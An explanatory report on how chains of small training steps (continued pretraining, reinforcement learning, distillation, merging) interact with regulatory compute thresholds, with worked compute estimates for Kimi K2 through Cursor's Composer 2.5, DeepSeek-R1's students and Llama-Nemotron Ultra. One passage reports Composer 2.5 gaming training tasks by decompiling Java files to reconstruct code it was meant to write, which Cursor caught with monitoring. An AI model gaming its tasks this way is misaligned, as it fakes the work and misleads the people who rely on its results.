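# Reaching frontier capability through chains of individually small training steps

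## Training compute, thresholds and the ways to add capability in steps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Since 2023 governments have used compute thresholds, which are set amounts of training compute, to decide which models deserve special oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A United States executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

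A compute threshold is easiest to apply when a developer trains a model from scratch in one long run. Many developers now instead take a finished model, their own or somebody else's, and train it further, combine it with other models, or add software that makes it more useful. The same developer or another one may then modify the result, creating a chain of modifications. Each step may use far less computation than the threshold, yet the last model might have frontier capability, meaning that it performs as well as the best models of its day. Whether a rule applies to that model depends on how the rule adds up computation across the steps.

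### Pretraining, post-training and the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and changes the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. This stage gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes practice on chosen examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

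For most language models a short formula gives the compute of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from on its methods page, *Estimation*. For each parameter, the model performs about two operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, counts as having 10 billion.

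The European Commission (2025) gives an example in the annex to its guidelines for model providers. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The run would have needed about 130 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a model close to a threshold may fall on either side of it depending on who makes the estimate and how.

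Compute adds up across runs. Suppose somebody trains the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model on another 33 billion tokens. That step costs about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP, one per cent of the original run, and ten such steps would raise the total by a tenth. Or take a larger invented case: a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, followed by four rounds of further training at 10^24 each. Every run stays below 10^25, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. (Reinforcement learning costs more than the formula suggests, because the model first has to write out its attempts, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token.)

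### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list six properties that make compute a useful trigger for regulation. The most important to their argument is its link with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage when someone misuses it or it fails. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these correlations is imperfect, so compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk".

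Their other arguments are mostly practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins, because it has to plan for the chips and the money, so a regulator can ask for precautions before anyone uses the model. Tests of what the model can do come too late for that. Cloud companies can confirm the amount of compute without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold exempts university laboratories and most start-ups.

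They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine what else it must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also supports filtering by compute, arguing that without it every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which would burden small companies most. That seems right, but it only supports having some cheap filter and leaves open which computation the filter should include. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a stronger criticism from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, that the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute need not mean more risk.

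Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer that trains with less of it gets a weaker model. This is true for a fixed training method, but a developer could still stay under a threshold by dividing the same amount of compute among several training steps, if the rule applies to each step separately.

One fair reason in 2024 not to worry about training in small steps was that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, used little compute compared with pretraining. Heim and Koessler found that it usually used about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They therefore advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They also argued that scaling laws described only pretraining compute, and that so many developers fine-tune the same model that measuring every version again would be a heavy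 burden. Counting only pretraining was also common practice. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run. Under that convention, later training doesn't add to a model's compute figure.

The assumption no longer holds for some models. For example, Cursor, a coding software company, says that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went to additional training on top of an open base model.

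Heim has changed his own position and co-authored the Joint Research Centre study, in which Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly updates the parameters of the final model. They estimate that fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Meta's Llama 3, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training. They write that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier.

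Even while the assumption held, regulators could learn little from it about a model's ability, because it concerned compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, while o1, which was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, scored 77% at its high setting. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, rather than from the training itself. Still, a training step that uses few FLOP can improve a model substantially, and a threshold based on FLOP doesn't measure that improvement.

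### The kinds of step

Fine-tuning usually uses a smaller and more specific dataset than pretraining. Continued pretraining is a larger-scale version that trains a finished base model on another large body of general or specialised text.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's training run can use a modest amount of compute even when the teacher's used an enormous amount.

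Merging combines the parameters of separately trained models into one model, for instance by averaging them, with little or no further training.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to plan and retry. Claude Code, for example, turns Anthropic's Claude models into a coding assistant with access to files and other tools. A scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, so any extra computation goes into running the model (inference compute) rather than training it.

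The 6 × parameters × tokens estimate suits some of these steps better than others. It works well for fine-tuning. For distillation, it counts the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. For a merge, the result depends on which compute is counted. Averaging the models takes almost none, but training all of them may take a great deal, and Erben and colleagues warn that this total can rise without a proportional rise in capability. For a scaffold, the estimate is zero. Ansari compared the European, American and British threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

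### Who takes the steps, and what adds up

One kind of chain forms when a single developer improves its own model over time. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. A developer in this position has every figure it needs to calculate the chain's total training compute.

In other cases, several developers build on each other's releases. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone may download an open-weight model's parameters and modify them. A developer in Cursor's position benefits from compute that others used and that it may be unable to measure.

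One developer could also split a single training run into parts that each stay below a threshold, though the evidence for this is thinner. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists several techniques that could produce a frontier model below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models and using more compute at inference. But developers use all of these for ordinary reasons, mainly cost, so the list doesn't show that anyone has used them to avoid a rule. The incentive is clear, however, and Erben and colleagues expect every regulatory definition of compute to encourage designs that technically comply but defeat the rule's purpose.

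Deliberate splitting may look exactly like gradual improvement to an outsider, because both can involve the same training runs in the same order, with only the developer's motive differing. A rule based on intent therefore needs evidence of what the developer planned. A rule that adds up all the compute avoids that need, but it also covers a small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model for a week.

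In all of these situations, whether capability accumulates along the chain is a separate question from whether the rule's compute count does. Capability accumulates if, for example, five modest improvements leave the model much better than one would have, and experiments can test this. The count accumulates if compute from earlier steps carries over to the later model. That depends on how the law is drafted, and a legislature could change it without changing what any model can do. If capability accumulates but the count does not, a very capable model can stay below the threshold. The threshold can also cover a model that gives little reason for concern when the count grows without a gain in capability, as may happen with merging.

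A legal compute threshold also doesn't mark the frontier. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, and they were never all among the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories. A chain of training steps can likewise pass 10^25 FLOP and still produce a model well below the frontier.

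Frontier models can also fall below a compute threshold. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, so on these estimates every earlier frontier model was below the threshold in the American order. Transformer defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had always been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern within a year. It led the field on its release in August 2025, and it very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected this exception to be temporary, since post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of total compute for long. Another problem with fixed thresholds is that the number of models above them keeps rising. Extrapolating from past releases, Epoch AI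 projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and most of those 200 will be far from the frontier.

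## From Kimi K2 to Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5, the coding model that Cursor released in May 2026, came from a chain of training steps at two companies. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 and then trained it further to make Kimi K2.5. Cursor used K2.5 to make Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 two months later. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, both Composers started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), so Composer 2.5 inherited none of the changes that Cursor had made to the parameters of Composer 2.

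### Moonshot's two pretraining runs

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active per token. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, which the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) rounds to 15 trillion. To make K2.5, Moonshot ran a second pretraining on roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and video. It also trained the model on another 0.7 trillion tokens to prepare it for much longer inputs.

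Moonshot then fine-tuned K2.5 on text examples and applied reinforcement learning to both text and image tasks. The team was surprised to find that reinforcement learning on images also raised some text scores. For example, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. The gain is small, and the image tasks included scientific questions, but the team ran GPQA Diamond as a text-only test, so the benefit carried over from images to text.

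### Cursor's two stages

Cursor considered three open-weight models as its base: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for three tests of what each model knew about programming libraries, how well it could reconstruct a file after many edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. K2.5 did best on the first test and DeepSeek V3.2 on the other two. Cursor chose K2.5 because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

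Cursor deliberately ignored how well the candidate base models worked as coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, because it believed reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. If that is right, a regulator who tests a base model as an agent on the day of its release will learn little about how capable an agent it will become after someone else trains it further.

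The first stage of Cursor's own training was continued pretraining on a large body of data, most of it code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on sequences of about 32,000 tokens and a smaller part on sequences of about 256,000. The stage ended with a short fine-tune on selected coding tasks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano describes this stage as "almost sort of pre-training scale".

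Cursor also tested whether the benefit of continued pretraining lasts through reinforcement learning. It gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller open-weight model, different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short fine-tune and the same reinforcement learning run. The copies that predicted code better after the fine-tune also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that a gain from one training step can carry into the next, though it comes from three versions of one small model.

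The second stage was reinforcement learning in Cursor's own scaffold, which the company calls a "harness". Cursor set up virtual machines that closely imitated its customers' sessions, each with a codebase, a command line and the usual tools. It rewarded good coding style and communication as well as correct solutions, and penalised needless effort on easy tasks. A long session can exceed the amount of text the model can take in, so the model learned to summarise its work and continue from the summary, which is usually the scaffold's job. During this stage the model's best result over several attempts rose along with its average, which is relevant to whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out what the model already has.

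Cursor repeated both stages for Composer 2.5. For continued pretraining it replaced the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and for reinforcement learning it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, the model had to rebuild it, and the program's own tests determined the reward. Cursor also added a way to correct single mistakes in a long session. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a hint at that point, then trained the model to make the same predictions without the hint as it made with it. This is a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student.

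During training, Composer 2.5 learned to get around certain tasks. In one case, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct code it was supposed to work out itself. Cursor says it found such cases with monitoring tools.

Composer 2 may still have contributed indirectly to Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Composer* page describes a system in which earlier Composer versions set up and check reinforcement learning environments. A compute count that follows the parameters from model to model misses such contributions.

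### How the base model came to light

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer posting on X as Fynn found an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API responses. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), he said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute.

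Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and described an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and runs part of Cursor's training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. The technical report and the announcement of Composer 2.5 both name K2.5.

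People argued mainly about credit and openness, but the episode also matters for compute rules. Without Fynn's discovery, the public might not have known that Composer 2 inherited any compute, and Robinson might never have given the figure that estimates of its total compute depend on. A regulator that wants to count inherited compute needs either developers to declare their base models or a way to detect them.

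### The compute, step by step

The usual formula, six times the active parameters times the tokens, covers Moonshot's part:

Kimi K2: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K2.5's second run: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Together that is about 5.9 × 10^24. The stage for longer inputs adds only about 2%.

Cursor has disclosed its share of the total compute instead of token counts. If 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of Composer 2's compute, the total is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cursor added 1.8 × 10^25. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its share at 85%. If the same 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP is the remaining 15%, the total is about 3.9 × 10^25, and Cursor added 3.3 × 10^25.

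| Model | Starts from | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | nothing | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 51% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 15% |

The two Composer rows are much less certain than the Kimi rows, partly because it is unclear what Cursor counted as "the base". For Composer 2.5, Cursor's chart shows Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training separately, so the 15% seems to cover both of Moonshot's runs. Robinson was less specific about Composer 2. If he counted only Moonshot's second run as the base, Composer 2's total would be half as large, about 1.2 × 10^25.

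People also disagreed about which total the quarter referred to. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) described it as a share of pretraining. That can hardly be right, since Cursor would then have needed about 92 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, three times what Moonshot used in both runs together. Synopticon Research quotes Sanger's phrase "a 4× scale-up" and points out that the 4× may or may not include the base. If it doesn't, Composer 2's total rises to about 2.9 × 10^25.

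This total leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning, because the company has not published how much compute it used for it. If post-training made up 20% of K2.5's compute, the share that Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek's R1, K2.5 would come to 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2.5 would then come to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Cursor's 15% includes that post-training.

Finally, "compute" might mean FLOP, chip-hours or money. The shares differ between these measures because Cursor trained on new chips with low-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. It is also unclear whether Cursor counted the computation the model used to write its attempts during reinforcement learning. Cassano says in an efficient system this should take about a third as much computation as the updates, so leaving it out would lower the figure for reinforcement learning by about a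 quarter.

The ledger's figures are feasible given what is known of Cursor's operation. Cassano says the company has "tens of thousands of GPUs". If 10,000 of them each sustained 10^15 operations per second, a reasonable guess for recent chips at low precision, Cursor's part of the training would take about three weeks for Composer 2 and about five and a half weeks for Composer 2.5.

The implied number of tokens is harder to believe. If Cursor's continued pretraining was as long as K2.5's second run, about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would remain for reinforcement learning. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, two to write it and six to learn from it, that is enough for about 57 trillion tokens of attempts, nearly four times as many as Moonshot used to pretrain K2. The true number is probably well below that, because the formula leaves out attention, the part of the computation that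 relates each token to earlier ones, which takes a great deal of compute in long coding sessions. Even so, the reinforcement learning must have been enormous if Cursor's shares refer to FLOP.

An independent estimate is higher. In a post on X, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, elie (2026) calculated that Composer 2.5's compute budget could have pretrained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.7 times the ledger's total. If 15% of that compute was inherited from the base model, the base would have taken about 10^25 FLOP, much more than Moonshot's token counts support unless K2.5's post-training was very large.

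So the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But the ledger would have to overstate Cursor's contribution to Composer 2.5 more than threefold for the true figure to be below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Cursor's own training therefore very probably exceeds that threshold even without counting inherited compute, although Cursor's legal position depends on how each law treats companies that modify other companies' models. All of these estimates put the whole chain below 10^26 FLOP.

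### What the training achieved

Cursor tested Composer 2 on three sets of coding tasks. It built the first, CursorBench, from its own engineers' real sessions. The requests are short and vague, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. SWE-bench Multilingual uses reported bugs from public software projects, and the median solution changes at most ten lines. Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work on the command line. Where the table shows two numbers, the first is Cursor's measurement and the second is the score the model's developer reported. For Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first number comes from the public leaderboard instead.

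| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

On CursorBench, Cursor's training raised K2.5's score from far below those of the leading models to between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Cursor wrote this benchmark and ran it in the same harness it used to train Composer 2. K2.5 had never been trained in that harness, so part of the 25-point gain probably reflects familiarity with Cursor's tools.

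The public benchmarks support a smaller claim. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats K2.5 by 8.6 points when both run in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points against the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. Most of the 8.6-point gain could therefore be due to the harness K2.5 ran in. The Cursor Research Team describes the two models as similar on this test. The gain on Terminal-Bench depends less on which K2.5 score is used, at 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and 10.9 against Moonshot's reported score.

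Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, up from 52.2% for Composer 2. Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.8% and 64.3% at their highest settings, but both scored lower than Composer 2.5 at their default settings. On both public benchmarks, Composer 2.5 nearly equalled Opus 4.7. It scored two points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

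*Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports similar results from an outside test. The model scored 62 on the firm's index of coding agents, compared with 48 for Composer 2, 66 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. The standard version of Composer 2.5 cost about a sixtieth as much per task as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Nearly all of its gain over Composer 2 came from one of the index's three parts, a set of difficult software repairs, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two parts rose by two and three points. Because the gains can be this uneven, it is risky to describe a training step by a single number.

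By May 2026, the chain had come close to the frontier in coding. The results cover almost no other abilities, and Cursor had little interest in them. Cassano compares a model to a storage drive with limited space, which Cursor wanted to fill with software engineering "inside Cursor and inside Cursor only". Such training might have weakened K2.5 in other areas. For example, K2.5 accepts images and video, while *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists Composer 2.5 as accepting only text. Showing frontier capability in general would require tests in science, law, medicine and other fields.

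The chain is also poor evidence that small steps are enough. Moonshot's second run used roughly as much compute as its first. Cursor then added about three times the compute of everything before it to make Composer 2, and nearly six times for Composer 2.5. A company that had to keep each step below 10^25 FLOP would have needed to divide Cursor's training into several parts to follow the same recipe. In principle it could do this by pausing and restarting the same run, but Cursor's results don't show how good the model would have been with a much smaller final step.

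### Does inheriting a model save much?

Matthew Barnett's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023) argues that reusing old models would bring only modest benefits at the frontier. It measures the benefit by dividing the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch by the compute a developer uses to build the new model from an old one. A result of 2 would mean that reuse helps as much as doubling the training compute.

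Suppose a developer trains one model a year, each run uses r times as much compute as the last, and every model inherits the full value of its predecessors. After many years the benefit approaches

1 + 1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = r / (r − 1)

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the trend Barnett used, the result is about 1.3, so perfect reuse over many generations is equivalent to at most about a 30% larger compute budget. Better algorithms also make each later FLOP more productive. Barnett put the combined growth from compute and algorithms at 10.5-fold a year, which lowers the result to 1.1.

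Real reuse may do worse, because a developer that trains old parameters further also keeps much of the old model's design, and so can use only a fraction of the algorithmic progress made since. In Barnett's equations, with 10.5-fold growth, that fraction must exceed about 90% for reuse to beat training from scratch in the long run. He expected developers to reuse parameters for a few rounds at most, and thought using the old model as a teacher for a new one was more promising.

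Barnett's argument predicts that the benefit of building on an earlier model shrinks as the new training steps grow, and the Kimi–Composer chain allows a rough test. Dividing each model's total compute by what its developer added gives 2.0 for K2.5, 1.3 for Composer 2 and 1.2 for Composer 2.5, which matches the prediction. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 from K2.5 instead of Composer 2, giving up 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier training, which fits the argument too. One likely reason is that it wanted its new optimiser and other improvements to take effect from continued pretraining onwards.

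However, the inherited share of 15% understates how much Composer 2.5 depends on Moonshot's work, because it treats every FLOP as interchangeable. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds at some of its tasks. If Cursor had started from random parameters, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP spent mostly on reinforcement learning would have achieved very little. K2.5 supplied the pretraining, which Cursor did not yet know how to do. Cassano explains that learning to pretrain first would have taken a very long time, whereas starting from an open model let Cursor get a useful product to customers quickly.

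Barnett's result also depends on rapid growth. As r falls towards 1, r / (r − 1) rises without limit. If a developer keeps all its steps the same size, perhaps to stay below a threshold, ten steps give the last model up to ten times the compute of a single step. Reuse is therefore most valuable to a developer whose steps are small, which is the case that matters most for compute thresholds. On compute alone, a chain of small steps can eventually pass any fixed threshold, but the developer would still fall behind a rival whose runs grow 4.2-fold a year. If both start with runs of the same size, five equal steps add up to five times the compute of the first run, while the rival's fifth yearly run alone uses 311 times the compute of its first.

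### The model trained from scratch

Cursor soon stopped depending on an inherited base for its largest models. When it announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. Ten times the ledger's total is 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP for Composer 2.5 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Composer 2. If those multiples are right, this single training run used more than 10^26 FLOP, while the whole Kimi–Composer chain had used less.

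At a company event in June, Cursor's chief executive Michael Truell said the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026). It appears to be Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI launched on 8 July and which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as the company's smartest model yet. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Its training data included research papers, scientific problems and trillions of tokens from the use of Cursor's products.

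Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own codebase in that data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage over the Composer models on CursorBench, so the company left that benchmark out of the published results.

If Grok 4.5 is the model that Cursor described, its inherited compute is zero, because none of its parameters came from Kimi or Composer. That figure leaves out the data and training methods that Cursor brought to the project, and its use of its previous model to help build the reinforcement learning environments.

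SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, the same week that Grok 4.6 came out. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* explains that the next version started from a new, larger base model. Composer 2.5 remained available as a smaller, cheaper model, and Cursor said it would release more models of that size.

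## Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs

Cursor built on Moonshot's work by copying the parameters of Moonshot's model. Distillation instead trains one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, generates or scores. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design and need not contain the teacher's parameters, so knowing whose parameters a model started from will not reveal its teacher.

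### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method needs only the teacher's written answers. The developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, then fine-tunes the student to predict those answers token by token.

The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. At every position, a language model gives each possible next token a probability, while a written answer records only the token that the model picked. If a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with 90% on Canberra and 8% on Sydney, those numbers tell the student which mistake is tempting as well as which answer is right. The developer trains the student to minimise

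−Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

summed over all possible next tokens. As Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, explains, training on sampled answers aims at the same target on average. The probabilities just carry more information per token. To get them in full, a developer usually has to run the teacher itself.

Both methods share a weakness because they train the student only on text that the teacher produced. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation not covered by its training data, and its errors can compound over a long answer.

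On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade every token. Each token costs the student

log p(student) − log p(teacher),

which is large when the student was confident in a token that the teacher finds unlikely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one verdict on a whole attempt, so the student learns that its answer was wrong but not where it went wrong. Lu compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, learning from written answers to watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 worked in a similar way, with the hinted model as the coach. Lu also uses the method to restore behaviour that a model lost in later training.

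### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company made it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

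The work on R1 itself used 147,000 GPU-hours, including 101,000 for an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. At a plausible sustained rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, this comes to about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the total. This share is well below the 20% that Erben and colleagues estimated, but it excludes failed experiments.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 worked examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only correct ones. According to the paper's appendix, these answers came from an intermediate version of R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, and each model went through them two or three times. The six models received no reinforcement learning.

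DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one of the students, for more than 10,000 steps to find out whether the teacher was necessary. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME 2024 (a school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
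|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Intermediate R1 | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test and probably used less compute. The reinforcement learning run made 512 attempts per step, or at least 5.1 million in total. If these were as long as the distillation examples, the run took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly three to four times as much as the distillation. The distilled model came within two points of the intermediate R1 in competition mathematics but was six to nine points behind in science and programming.

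Such gains can be narrow. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME against GPT-4o's 9.3%, and Guo and colleagues describe it as superior to the best closed models. It also earned a higher rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, with 954 to GPT-4o's 759. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 49.9%, and about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench.

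### Llama-Nemotron Ultra

The chip company NVIDIA used distillation twice in a longer chain of training steps. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, into a smaller reasoning model called Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

NVIDIA first compressed the model. For each layer, it trained several replacements that needed less compute to imitate the original, some with a smaller feed-forward part and some with no attention. A solver then picked one version of each layer for the best quality within limits on speed and memory. NVIDIA also fused some consecutive layers so that they could run in parallel. These changes cut the model from 405 to 253 billion parameters and made it respond 1.71 times as fast.

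NVIDIA had trained the replacement layers separately, and they did not work together perfectly. It repaired the model with distillation on 65 billion tokens, followed by continued pretraining on 88 billion. The model then scored 88.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 88.6% for the original, and 80.4% on MATH-500, compared with 69.6%.

NVIDIA next fine-tuned the model on 33 million synthetic examples, nearly all of them mathematics or code. DeepSeek-R1 generated the examples that contained long reasoning, about 3.9 million in all. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning on science and mathematics problems for about 140,000 GPU-hours, and finished with short runs to make the model follow instructions and chat well.

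| Stage | Size | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 405 to 253 billion parameters | not published | 1.71 times as fast |
| Distillation | 65 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | no separate score published |
| Continued pretraining | 88 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | MATH-500: 80.4%, against 69.6% for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Fine-tuning | 33 million examples | at least 3 × 10^22 | GPQA Diamond: 66.4%, against 43.4% for Llama 3.1 405B |
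| Reinforcement learning | 140,000 GPU-hours | 2 × 10^23 | GPQA Diamond: 76.0%, after the final runs as well |
| Instruction and chat training | under 150 steps | small | instruction-following: 83.2% to 88.9% |

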